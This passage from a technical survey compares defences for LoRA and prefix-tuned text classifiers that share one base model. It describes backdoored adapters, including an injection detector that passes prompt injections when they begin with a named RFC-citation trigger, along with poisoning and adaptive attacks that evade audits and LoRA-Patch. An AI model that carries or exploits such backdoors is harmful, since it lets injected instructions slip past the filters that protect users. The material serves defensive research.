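where ΔW₁ and ΔW₂ are the two updates and w₁ and w₂ are their weights. *Rethinking Inter-LoRA Orthogonality in Adapter Merging* (2025) gives this as the common method and cites evidence that updates pointing in similar directions merge poorly. *From Memorization to Parameter Interference* (2025) cites findings that merging LoRA-adapted models is harder than merging fully fine-tuned ones and often hurts performance considerably.

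A theoretical result is more encouraging, but it concerns clean accuracy. *A Margin Perspective on LoRA* (2026) studies linear classifiers whose training examples are nearly at right angles to one another. It proves that, under certain conditions, merging the LoRA modules leaves a positive margin on every task, meaning that the right label scores higher than any other.

A positive margin can still be too small to withstand an attack. Suppose the right label leads by 3 points on a clean text and the defence limits an attack's effect to 2 points, leaving a lead of 1. If adding a task module cuts the clean lead to 1.5, the model still labels the clean text correctly, but the same attack now makes the model choose the wrong label. Clean accuracy wouldn't reveal the lost robustness, so the operator has to test the combined system by attacking it.

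Mou, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace*, come closest to testing whether defences can accumulate. They trained LoRA modules to refuse jailbreaks in three rounds, adding five new types of jailbreak each time. For Llama-3.1-8B, the attack success rate on one jailbreak test fell from 18.3% to 10.8%, then 5.8%, then 1.5%. The model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell only from 54.5 to 53.7. In a separate comparison, training all the weights on safety data alone cut the MMLU score to 9.3, while training with LoRA left it at 53.5.

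Mou and colleagues explain this by showing that the LoRA update is mostly orthogonal to the base model's weights. This helps preserve the base model's abilities, which these tests measure. But a task module is a separate update, and the defence could overlap with that module even if it is orthogonal to the base weights.

It might be possible to reduce overlap between modules. *Adapter Merging Reactivates Latent Reasoning Traces* (2026) tests removing the conflicting part of one LoRA update before merging it with another. This sometimes worked better than removing a random direction. The test used only 40 examples and no attacks, so it is just a starting point for merging defences.

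### Fine-tuning after the defence

An operator could instead harden the shared model once and then train every task module on top of it, so a hundred tasks would need only one defence. However, ordinary task training rewards only correct answers on clean texts, so it could undo the protection.

Later fine-tuning often weakens safety training in chat models. *CSULoRA* (2026) cites evidence that this can happen even when the fine-tuning data is harmless, and *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation* (2025) cites similar findings for LoRA. Freezing the base weights evidently doesn't prevent it, because the new module can change how the model uses them. In Li and colleagues' experiments on images, robustness also fell during later fine-tuning while clean accuracy rose. These results don't measure how much protection a defended text classifier would lose, but they are a good reason to expect some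 loss.

Several methods try to keep the protection in place. SaLoRA, as *CSULoRA* describes it, adds a fixed safety module and chooses the task module's starting values to suit the task. Another method, SafeDelta, estimates the damage after fine-tuning and corrects the weight changes. *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation* frames the problem as a constraint:

minimise the task error, subject to change in answers to harmful requests ≤ ε.

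For a text classifier, the constraint would have to cover attacked texts instead of harmful requests. The operator would then need attacked texts for each task, which brings back much of the work that a shared defence was meant to avoid.

It is safer to train the defence last. The operator trains the task module, freezes it, and then trains a ReFT or LoRA defence with the task module attached, so the defence learns from the activations it will receive in deployment. For a hundred tasks on Llama, the ReFT modules would add about 200 MB. Each task would need its own adversarial training run, and retraining a task module would mean retraining its defence.

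## Adapters that arrive already backdoored

The defences described so far protect a clean classifier from altered text. In a modular deployment, the classifier itself may contain a backdoor, because a team can download a task module from a public hub instead of training one. A backdoor can also enter through the data an operator uses to train a module, or through the shared base model.

### A clean test score and a hidden phrase

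Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, studied modules that detect prompt injections, which are texts containing instructions meant to hijack a language model. The base model was Qwen 2.5 1.5B, and each module labelled texts as injections or benign. A backdoored module labelled 95.7% of clean test texts correctly, the same as a clean module. But when the texts began with the phrase "per RFC 8472 section 3.2", it labelled all 60 injections in the test set as benign, while the clean module missed one. An RFC is a numbered document about internet standards, so the phrase would look harmless in a log.

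Tests with altered inputs are unlikely to reveal a backdoor. A synonym attack such as PWWS would rarely produce the trigger phrase by chance. Detectors for altered inputs look for misused words or predictions close to the decision boundary, but a trigger can be ordinary English, and the module may predict the attacker's label confidently because it was trained to treat that label as correct. A rewriter trained to reverse synonym swaps has not been trained to delete a trigger such as a citation. A smoothing certificate that covers insertions would apply to a short trigger only if the module can classify texts with most of their words missing, which the defender can't assume because the attacker controlled its training.

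### Training LoRA on poisoned data

An operator who trains a module on data from strangers risks both backdoors and untargeted poisoning. Untargeted poisoning, such as flipping labels at random, lowers accuracy on all inputs.

Liang and colleagues compared LoRA with full fine-tuning of BERT-large on six two-class tasks. With flipped labels, LoRA did slightly worse than full fine-tuning on SST-2. The gap was larger on two other tasks, and it grew with the share of flipped labels. With a backdoor, LoRA did up to 30% better on texts containing the trigger.

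Their explanation starts from the neural tangent kernel, which measures how much training on one text changes the model's output for another. Let a and a′ be the activations that two texts produce at the input to a layer. Apart from a term that both methods share, the layer's contribution to the kernel is

full fine-tuning: a·a′
LoRA: (Aa)·(Aa′),

where A is LoRA's first matrix. At rank 8, A reduces BERT-large's 1,024 numbers to 8, so training responds only to differences between texts that survive this reduction. A backdoor requires the model to learn the trigger separately from everything else, and with so few directions available, that is harder. Flipped labels do the most damage when their effect spreads to ordinary texts, and for that the lack of separate directions helps the attacker.

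The theory assumes an extremely wide network whose kernel stays constant during training. In the experiments, the initial size of A barely affected the results for flipped labels, contrary to the prediction. As predicted, higher ranks resisted flipped labels better and backdoors worse, so no single rank is best against both.

LoRA can also be more robust than full fine-tuning and still be easy to backdoor. On the generative model LLaMA-3.2-3B, three backdoors worked 87% to 93% of the time after full fine-tuning and 85% to 89% after LoRA. Lelle found that rank had a larger effect. The same poisoned data produced a backdoor that worked 53% of the time at rank 8 and always at ranks 16 and 32. This finding is little help to someone who downloads a finished module, because its publisher chose the rank.

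### RoRA: forgetting a backdoor in the base model

A poisoned base model threatens every task that shares it. Full fine-tuning on clean data can overwrite some of the damage, but LoRA leaves the poisoned weights in place. Luong and Chen (2026), in *Why LoRA Fails to Forget*, argue that the main problem is the weakness of LoRA's update rather than its low rank. They measure a matrix's strength by its largest singular value σ, the most it can stretch any vector. This value is far smaller for LoRA's update ΔW than for the base weights W₀.

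For a single linear layer, they derive how much an operator must scale up the update before the right label beats the attacker's:

s > [ρ_bd / (ρ_cl − ρ_tr)] × σ(W₀)/σ(ΔW)

Here ρ_bd is the strength of the backdoor, ρ_cl is how strongly the update favours the right label on clean text, and ρ_tr is how much the trigger disturbs the update's effect. If the base weights are 20 times as strong as the update and the three values are 0.5, 0.6 and 0.1, the scale must exceed 20. Raising ρ_cl to 0.8 and cutting ρ_tr to zero lowers the threshold to 12.5.

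Their method, RoRA, changes LoRA in three ways:

1. During training, it randomly drops 10% of the base weights' contribution, so the module has to learn more of the task itself.
2. It penalises overlap between the module and the main directions of the base weights, where the backdoor may lie.
3. After training, it scales up each layer's update until its largest singular value matches that of the base weights.

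The proof has a gap because it assumes a minimum strength for the backdoor where it needs a maximum. Setting ρ_bd to 1, its largest possible value, fixes this. But because ρ_cl − ρ_tr can't exceed 1, RoRA's scale is then never quite large enough for the guarantee, so the case for RoRA depends on experiments.

The table gives results for BERT-large. Each cell shows clean accuracy, then the attack success rate, which here is the share of texts with the trigger that receive the attacker's label. CR is a collection of customer reviews.

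| Trigger and task | Full fine-tuning (%) | LoRA | RoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare word, SST-2 | 93.1 / 77.6 | 92.0 / 99.7 | 92.5 / 7.5 |
| Rare word, CR | 90.5 / 43.2 | 89.5 / 92.6 | 88.7 / 2.7 |
| Rare word, CoLA | 83.3 / 99.6 | 79.9 / 100 | 83.3 / 4.9 |
| Sentence, SST-2 | 92.5 / 68.2 | 92.5 / 100 | 91.7 / 10.5 |
| Sentence, CR | 91.4 / 27.7 | 88.9 / 84.2 | 89.3 / 1.5 |
| Sentence, CoLA | 83.8 / 100 | 80.7 / 100 | 81.9 / 60.1 |

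RoRA beat full fine-tuning in every comparison and lost little or no clean accuracy. It did worst against the sentence trigger on CoLA, which still worked 60% of the time with BERT and 75% with RoBERTa.

The defender needs clean labelled data for each task, but doesn't need to know the trigger. The finished module is no larger than an ordinary one, and each training step on BERT took 100 milliseconds instead of 94. Choosing the settings is harder, because a defender who doesn't know the trigger can't measure how often the attack still succeeds, and clean accuracy wouldn't reveal it. For LLaMA on SST-2 with the rare-word trigger, dropping 10% of the base weights left an attack success rate of about 2%, but dropping only 5% left it at 54%.

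He, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Certifying Language Model Robustness with Fuzzed Randomized Smoothing*, offer a guarantee for the same situation. They add random noise to the upper layers during fine-tuning, then make several noisy copies of the model, which vote on randomly altered versions of each text. A search concentrates the alterations on passages that strongly affect the output. At a chosen confidence level, the vote on a text with a trigger matches the answer that a never-poisoned model would give to the original text, as long as

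edit distance ≤ R × L,

where L is the text's length in tokens and R is the certified radius. With an R of 0.1, the guarantee covers two edits to a 20-token text, too few for a five-word trigger. The noisy copies also fit poorly with a single shared base model.

### Probing and scanning a downloaded module

RoRA can't help with a module that someone else has already trained. Lelle tested two ways to decide whether to reject one.

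Behavioural probing prepends each of about 20 candidate phrases to known injections and records how often the module classifies the injections as benign. The test reports the average rate across all phrases and the gap between the highest rate for any phrase and that average. The gap was 0.02 for a clean module and 0.70 for one with a reliable backdoor. With 21 phrases and 60 injections, the test takes 1,260 runs of the classifier.

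The phrases have to resemble the trigger but don't have to include it. The backdoored Qwen module learned to react to "RFC" followed by a number. Other RFC references with a section number worked 96% of the time, while similar citations of other standards worked 17% of the time. Llama 3.2 1B, trained with the same trigger, reacted to the word "per" instead, so a defender can't predict which feature a module will learn.

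Lelle set the thresholds using 4 clean and 30 backdoored modules.

| Phrases in the test | Backdoored modules caught |
|---|---|
| Some RFC references | 30 of 30 |
| No RFC references | 25 by the gap, 26 by the average |

All the missed modules had unreliable backdoors. A longer trigger made of common words was much harder to find. When no test phrase resembled it, three backdoored modules had gaps of 0.019 to 0.031, a range that includes the 0.029 gap of a clean module. The average flagged two of the three, and the third was on the threshold.

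The test also depends on knowing which mistake the attacker wants. This is obvious for an injection filter, but for a news classifier the operator would have to check every possible wrong label.

Weight scanning requires no phrases and doesn't run the model. The program calculates the size of LoRA's update to each of 196 weight matrices, adjusted for the matrix's dimensions, and scores the module by the standard deviation of those sizes. On Qwen 1.5B, every backdoored module scored higher than every clean one, but the lowest backdoored score was only about 1% above the highest clean score. That gap is about a third of the spread among the four clean modules.

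The separation disappeared on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, where a random backdoored module had a 65% chance of scoring higher than a random clean one. Guessing would give 50%. The threshold also depends on LoRA's rank. A threshold set for rank 16 missed every backdoored module at rank 8 and flagged every clean one at rank 32, so an operator needs clean reference modules for each base model and rank. Probing carried over to the larger model without a new threshold.

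Neither method removes a backdoor. Rejecting a module prevents its attack entirely, and accepting one leaves the attack success rate and clean accuracy unchanged. False alarms are a bigger problem than the results suggest, because Lelle set each threshold at the highest score among only four clean modules. A fifth clean module from the same source would have a one-in-five chance of scoring above the threshold. Modules trained by strangers with other data and settings would probably vary more.

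### LoRA-Patch: steering a suspect module

An operator may want to keep a suspect module if there is no good substitute. In *LoRA-Patch*, Huo, Jiang and colleagues (2026) correct the module's activations while it runs. They worked with chat models whose modules had a backdoor that made the models comply with harmful requests. In each of the last eight layers, they calculate a "refusal direction" by subtracting the average activation for harmless prompts from the average for harmful ones. They do this once for the trusted base model and once with the suspect module attached.

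Let b be the base model's direction, scaled to length 1, and let o be the part of the suspect direction at right angles to b, also scaled to length 1. The patch changes every activation h in those layers to

h + 1.1b + 0.6o.

If b is (1, 0) and the suspect direction is (0.6, 0.8), then o is (0, 1), and the patch adds (1.1, 0.6) to every activation. This vector doesn't depend on the text, so the patch always pushes activations towards refusal by the same amount.

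The table gives averages over five backdoors, for modules trained on GSM8K's mathematics problems or CommonsenseQA's questions about everyday knowledge.

| Model and task | Attack success, before / after (%) | Task accuracy, before / after (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, GSM8K | 76.8 / 39.0 | 72.3 / 70.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 73.7 / 40.2 | 70.6 / 69.2 |
| Mistral-7B, GSM8K | 78.2 / 50.1 | 59.7 / 57.4 |
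| Llama-3-8B, CommonsenseQA | 73.5 / 42.0 | 82.4 / 82.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, CommonsenseQA | 75.4 / 60.4 | 79.7 / 80.2 |
| Mistral-7B, CommonsenseQA | 78.6 / 71.1 | 80.2 / 79.9 |

Even in the best case, the trigger worked more than a third of the time. Huo and colleagues also tested an adaptive attacker, who trained the module to keep its refusal directions close to the base model's. On Llama-3, average attack success was 79% before the patch for both the ordinary and the adaptive attack. The patch cut it to 35% for the ordinary attack but only to 62% for the adaptive one.

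The defender needs a trusted base model, access to its activations, and small sets of harmful and harmless prompts. Building the patch for Llama-3 took 15 seconds. The patch would take up 128 KB if stored as one combined vector per layer, at 4 bytes per number.

This probably would not work for text classifiers. A sentiment classifier, for example, has no safe label, so constantly pushing it towards "negative" would make it biased. A chat model can usually refuse safely, so pushing it towards refusal does limited harm, although school mathematics is a poor test of whether the model now refuses harmless requests that sound sensitive.

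### Every update needs another audit

An audit covers one version of one file. If a hundred tasks use downloaded modules and each module is updated four times a year, the operator must run 400 audits a year. At a false-alarm rate of one in five, about 80 sound modules a year would need further investigation or replacement. A new base model also adds work, because the operator needs new reference modules before scanning weights again.

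Once someone finds a trigger, checking modules for it is easy. Testing one phrase on 60 texts with each of a hundred modules takes 6,000 runs, or about a minute at the speed of Yang and Liu's classifier. Until someone finds the trigger, a backdoored module that passed the audit stays in service. Further training on clean data may not remove the backdoor. When Huo and colleagues trained the backdoored Llama-3 modules on 300 clean mathematics problems, average attack success went from 76.8% to 78.4%.

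## The cost of each defence across many tasks

Suppose one operator runs a hundred text classifiers on GPT-2 medium. The deployment is invented, and the arithmetic rests on four assumptions:

- Each task has as many training texts as SST-2 (6,920) and its own 10-position prefix, trained for 100 passes.
- Each task receives 10,000 texts a day, so the service handles a million. They are about as long as SST-2's reviews.
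- Training and classification run at the speeds Yang and Liu measured on Nvidia 3090 GPUs.
- Every defence works with a prefix. Yang and Liu tested this for adversarial training, augmentation and test-time tuning. Nguyen and Le tested mixing only with adapters, and the inventors of the voting methods fine-tuned whole models.

### Storage, training and passes for a hundred tasks

Total storage is the base model, plus a hundred times whatever each task needs, plus anything the tasks share:

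- Full copies: 100 × 725 MB = 72.5 GB
- Prefixes: 725 + 100 × 1.9 = 915 MB
- Prefixes with projection matrices for test-time tuning: 725 + 100 × (1.9 + 12) = 2,115 MB
- Three prefixes per task, for mixing with two known attacks: 725 + 100 × 3 × 1.9 = 1,295 MB
- Prefixes and one shared T5-base rewriter: 915 + 840 = 1,755 MB

The training multiple in the table compares each defence with ordinary prefix-tuning. Every defence needs training for a new task or a new base model, so the last column lists only other changes that require training.

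| Defence | Storage | Training multiple | Passes per text | Base model unchanged | Other retraining triggers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.9 GB | 1 | 1 | Yes | None |
| Adversarial training, full copies | 72.5 GB | Not reported | 1 | No | None |
| Adversarial training, prefixes | 0.9 GB | 4.8 | 1 | Yes | None |
| Augmentation with PWWS texts | 0.9 GB | 22 | 1 | Yes | New attack |
| Mixing, two known attacks | 1.3 GB | 3.4 | 4 | Yes | New attack |
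| Test-time tuning | 2.1 GB | 1.0 | About 3.3, by time | Yes | None |
| Voting over 100 copies | 0.9 GB | 0.8 to 2 | 100 | Yes, if a prefix can learn from damaged texts | New masking rate |
| Random-synonym detector (RS&V) | 0.9 GB and word lists | 1 | 26 | Yes | None |
| Shared rewriter | 1.8 GB | 1, plus the rewriter | 1, plus a rewrite | Yes | New attack, for the rewriter only |
| Low-rank defence module | 1.0 GB | Not reported | 1 | Yes, if trained on top of the task module | Any change to the task module |

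Some of these entries are estimates. The multiple for mixing assumes three ordinary training runs and two searches as slow as PWWS, which gives (3 × 370 + 2 × 75) / 370. The voting range comes from training times on Yelp reviews, where AdaptDel took slightly less time than an ordinary classifier and RanMASK took twice as long. The last row assumes a ReFT module of rank 64, which would take 0.5 MB on a model of this width. Adversarial training and test-time tuning were relatively slower on the larger data sets.

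The full copies of the model take much more storage than the other defences. Storage matters little when choosing among the others, because they all fit on one ordinary graphics card. They differ much more in daily computation. Processing a million texts a day takes about 2.7 GPU hours without a defence, 9 with test-time tuning, 11 with mixing and 71 with RS&V. Voting over 100 full-length copies of each text takes about 275 GPU hours, which would keep 11 or 12 GPUs running around the clock. Deleting 90% of the words might cut that to a tenth. The rewriter would add roughly a day of GPU time at the speed its developers measured, though they used different hardware.

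Adversarial training for all hundred prefixes takes a one-time total of 2,333 extra GPU hours. At this traffic, test-time tuning uses the same amount in a year, and voting over full-length copies uses it in nine days.

### Serving many modules in one batch

In these figures, a pass takes the same GPU time whichever module it uses. That holds only if the server can process texts for different tasks together, since running a GPU on one text at a time wastes most of its capacity. With LoRA, an operator can merge each module into the base weights, but then a batch can serve only one task. *S-LoRA* (Sheng, Cao and colleagues, 2023) keeps LoRA's two terms, W₀x and BAx, separate. The first term uses the same weights for every task, so the server computes it for the whole batch at once. The second term differs between tasks but needs far less arithmetic. A custom GPU program, called a kernel, collects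 each text's A and B and adds BAx to the first term.

S-LoRA stores all the modules in main memory and copies to the GPU only those that the current batch needs. It predicts from the queue which modules the next batch will use, and fetches them while the current batch is running. Modules share a pool of GPU memory with the KV cache, which holds the attention keys and values of tokens already processed. The pool is divided into pages the width of one activation, so modules of different ranks and texts of different lengths can use the same free space.

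Sheng and colleagues measured throughput, in requests per second, for Llama-7B with rank-8 modules on one 80 GB A100 GPU. They compared S-LoRA with the serving system vLLM, which ran a separate copy of the model with each module merged in, and with the Hugging Face PEFT library, which switches modules between batches.

| Modules | S-LoRA | Merged copies | PEFT library |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8.05 | 2.04 | 0.88 |
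| 100 | 7.99 | Out of memory | 0.25 |
| 1,000 | 7.64 | Out of memory | Not tested |
| 2,000 | 7.61 | Out of memory | Not tested |

S-LoRA's throughput fell by only 5% when the number of modules grew from 5 to 2,000. Each batch holds a limited number of requests, so the number of modules in use at once levels off even as many more are stored.

*Punica* (Chen, Ye and colleagues, 2023) describes a similar kernel that groups texts that use the same module. It reports 12 times the throughput of earlier systems, with 2 milliseconds of extra delay per generated token. Copying a module from main memory to the GPU also took about 2 milliseconds, and the server can do this during a generation step, which takes about 30 milliseconds. *LoRA Land* (2024) describes a public demonstration that used this kind of serving to run 25 fine-tuned Mistral-7B models for thousands of users on one A100.

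Chen and colleagues found almost no difference in speed between a batch that used one module and a batch that used many, possibly because they capped their batches at 32 requests. More recently, *LoRazor* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) fixed the batch at 256 requests and raised the number of different modules from 8 to 128. The time for one generation step on Mistral-7B rose from 35.72 to 80.04 milliseconds. Part of the cause is that vLLM reserves GPU work for each module as if the whole batch used it. With 256 requests in blocks of 16, vLLM reserves sixteen blocks for a module that serves ten requests and needs only one. Reserving only as many blocks as the busiest module needs made the LoRA part of the calculation about 28% faster.

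The hundred-task service would resemble the less favourable case. If all tasks are equally busy, a random batch of 256 texts includes texts from about 92 different tasks. Sheng and colleagues' synthetic traffic was concentrated on a few popular modules, so an operator with evenly spread traffic should expect a slowdown of more than 5%.

Other systems address the same bottleneck. *InfiniLoRA* (2026) moves the modules to separate GPUs and can accept on average 3.05 times as many requests per second as S-LoRA within the same delay limits, although total throughput rises by only 7.3%. LoRazor also stops using a module partway through generation, which together with its kernel changes gives up to 3.02 times the request throughput of vLLM. Stopping early would not help a classifier that answers with one token, because LoRazor always keeps the module in place while the model processes the input.

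Compression is more relevant, but risky for a defended module. *Compress then Serve* (2024) reports that compression raised throughput by a factor of 1.6 with over 1,000 modules. In *LoRAForge*, Li and Voigt (2026) cut 85 modules to about 7.7% of their parameters by keeping the directions in which each update is strongest. Average task scores fell by at most 1.2 points, and throughput rose by factors of 1.59 and 1.92 on two kinds of GPU. But task scores can stay high after a module loses its robustness. In He and colleagues' experiments with ReFT modules, rank 4 gave the same clean accuracy as rank 64 but almost no robustness. Operators should therefore test adversarially trained modules against attacks again after compressing them.

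### Which defences fit a shared batch

Adversarial training and augmentation fit without any changes, because the server sees an ordinary module. So does a fixed average of several modules. A rewriter can run as a separate service in front of the classifiers. A LoRA defence can also join a LoRA task module in a single file, because

B₁A₁x + B₂A₂x = [B₁ B₂][A₁; A₂]x,

which has the form of one module whose rank is the sum of the two. S-LoRA can handle this, since it accepts different ranks in one batch. With ranks from 8 to 64, it served 7.29 requests per second for 100 modules, compared with 7.99 when every rank was 8.

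Mixing fits less well because its last pass uses weights made for a single text. Merging those weights into the base model would be even worse. In Sheng and colleagues' tests, merging was faster than calculating modules separately when there was only one module, but slower when there were more than two, because the GPU was idle during each switch between modules.

With LoRA there may be a way around this. The server could leave the stored matrices alone and mix their outputs:

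h = W₀x + β·B₁A₁x + (1 − β)·B₂A₂x

It would then need only one number per module for each text. The result differs from that of Nguyen and Le, who average the matrices, so someone would have to measure its robustness. Finding β would also still require a pass with every module for each text.

Test-time tuning seems incompatible with a mixed batch, since one extra prefix can't suit 92 tasks that each have their own projection matrices. Tuning each text separately lowered accuracy under universal triggers from 85.72% to 73.09%, but an experiment by Yang and Liu suggests that most of this loss is avoidable. For larger batches, the program subtracts the batch's average activation before measuring the distance to the subspace, but it can't do this with a single text. When they subtracted the training texts' average instead, accuracy under universal triggers was 87.92% with one text at a time.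 Accuracy under VIPER fell from 43.99% to 40.25%, and the other results changed by about two points or less.

A server could therefore give each text in a mixed batch its own temporary prefix. Each prefix takes 240 KB, so 256 of them would take 60 MB. The software is harder, because the program has to calculate gradients through the bottom layers, but S-LoRA and Punica provide kernels for running a model forwards.

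Voting is simple to batch but takes far more compute, because a batch of 256 that once held 256 texts now holds the copies of only two. Batching does little to reduce the time the extra copies take, because a classifier spends nearly all its time reading its input. Chen and colleagues found that the time to read the inputs grew in proportion to their number, whereas going from 1 to 32 requests raised the time to generate a token only from 11 to 13 milliseconds when the sequences were short.

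### A new attack, a new task and a new base model

The table counts what the operator has to train or rebuild after each event. Estimated GPU hours are in brackets, assuming the new attack is as slow as PWWS and the new base model is as fast as the old one.

| Defence | A new attack appears | A task is added | The base model is replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 1 module (6) | 100 modules (617) |
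| Adversarial training | Nothing | 1 module (30) | 100 modules (2,950) |
| Augmentation with PWWS texts | 100 modules (13,750) | 1 module (138) | 100 modules (13,750) |
| Mixing, two known attacks | 100 modules (742) | 3 modules (21) | 300 modules (2,100) |
| Test-time tuning | Nothing | 1 module and 3 matrices (6) | 100 modules and 300 matrices (618) |
| Voting | Nothing | 1 module (5 to 12) | 100 modules (510 to 1,230) |
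| Shared rewriter | 1 rewriter (125 for the search, plus training) | 1 module (6) | 100 modules (617) |

When a new attack appears, augmentation takes by far the most compute to update, at 13,750 GPU hours. Searching once per training text, instead of on every pass, would reduce this to about 1,360. Mixing needs about half of that, but each new attack permanently adds 190 MB of storage and one more pass per text. After five such attacks, the operator would store eight prefixes per task and run nine passes per text.

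"Nothing" in the table means no retraining. The operator still has to run the new attack against the defended system to find out whether the defence withstands it. Running PWWS against the undefended classifiers would take about 33 GPU hours for all hundred test sets. A defence that slows each query slows the test by the same factor, so the test would take about 110 hours with test-time tuning and 3,300 with voting. Testing 100 texts per task would reduce the voting figure to about 180 hours, but the result would be less precise.

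Test-time tuning may also need new settings. Yang and Liu chose the step size and number of steps on development texts, and they got their best results by choosing them separately for each attack. When they fixed the settings in advance and mixed clean texts with attacked ones, or texts from two different attacks, accuracy on SST-2 was 0.4 to 5 points lower.

Most defences need little extra compute for each new task. Building the matrices for test-time tuning took one GPU minute on SST-2, but 70 minutes on AG's News and 12 hours on SNLI. Yang and Liu suggest using a random sample of the training texts to speed this up. A shared rewriter may protect a new task only weakly, so the operator should measure clean accuracy and accuracy under attack before relying on it.

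Replacing the base model invalidates every prefix, whatever the defence. A rewriter is the only major component that carries over. For mixing and augmentation, the operator has to search for attacked texts again, since the old ones were fitted to the old model. The operator also has to repeat every robustness test and needs new reference modules to audit downloaded ones. Both base models have to stay in service during the changeover, which takes only another 725 MB for GPT-2 medium.

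### The same service on a 7-billion-parameter model

Now suppose the operator moves the hundred tasks to Llama-7B, with a rank-8 LoRA module for each. Llama-7B has 32 layers and activations of 4,096 numbers. If LoRA changes the four attention matrices in every layer, one module has

32 × 4 × 8 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 8,388,608 parameters,

or 16 MB at 2 bytes each. The base model takes about 14 GB. A hundred full copies would need 1.4 TB, while one base model with a hundred modules needs 15.6 GB.

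At the higher rank of 64, each module takes 128 MB and the hundred together take 12.8 GB, nearly as much as the base model. Chen and colleagues put a typical LoRA module at 0.1% to 1% of the base model's size, so a hundred modules can add 10% to 100%.

We estimate computation by assuming that the time per text grows in proportion to the number of parameters, so each pass takes about 20 times as long as with GPT-2 medium. The last column gives the number of GPUs, running at full capacity, needed to process a million texts a day.

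| Defence | Storage | GPUs in constant use |
|---|---|---|
| None, or adversarial training | 15.6 GB | 2.3 |
| Shared T5-base rewriter | 16.4 GB | 3.4 |
| Test-time tuning, full matrices | 34.8 GB | 7.5 |
| Mixing, two known attacks | 18.8 GB | 9 |
| Voting over 100 full-length copies | 15.6 GB | 225 |

These GPU counts are probably too high, because they are based on the speed of research code on a consumer card. Efficient serving software on newer hardware could lower them severalfold, but the ratios between defences that rerun the base model would stay roughly the same.

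Storage still determines whether the tasks can share a base model. When they share one, even the largest total in the table fits in the main memory of one server, and the number of GPUs depends almost entirely on how often each text goes through the model. Only the projection matrices need storage that grows quickly, because their size rises with the square of the model's width. At 192 MB per task, they would take up more space than the base model, although storing only 100 leading directions per layer would reduce this to about 5 MB.

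Voting uses memory as well as time. One rank-8 module occupies as much GPU memory as the KV cache for 32 tokens. Processing 100 copies of a 20-token review together requires a cache for 2,000 tokens, or about 1 GB, which could otherwise hold more than 60 modules.

The rewriter adds proportionally less computation as the base model grows. With GPT-2 medium as the base model, it multiplied the computation per text by roughly ten, whereas with Llama-7B it adds about 50%. A much larger rewriter would therefore be practical with Llama-7B, and larger rewriters stopped more attacks in Gupta and colleagues' tests.

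Training time depends on how many passes LoRA needs. If five are enough, where the prefix took 100, the twentyfold increase in GPU time per pass cancels out and the hundred modules again take about 617 GPU hours. The undefended service would use that much in under two weeks. Fewer training passes would not shorten the search for attacked texts. One search through the training texts of all hundred tasks would take about 2,500 GPU hours, compared with 125 on GPT-2 medium. An operator who relies on mixing would also have to train a hundred new modules, so responding to each new attack would take about 3,100 GPU hours, five times as much as training the original modules.
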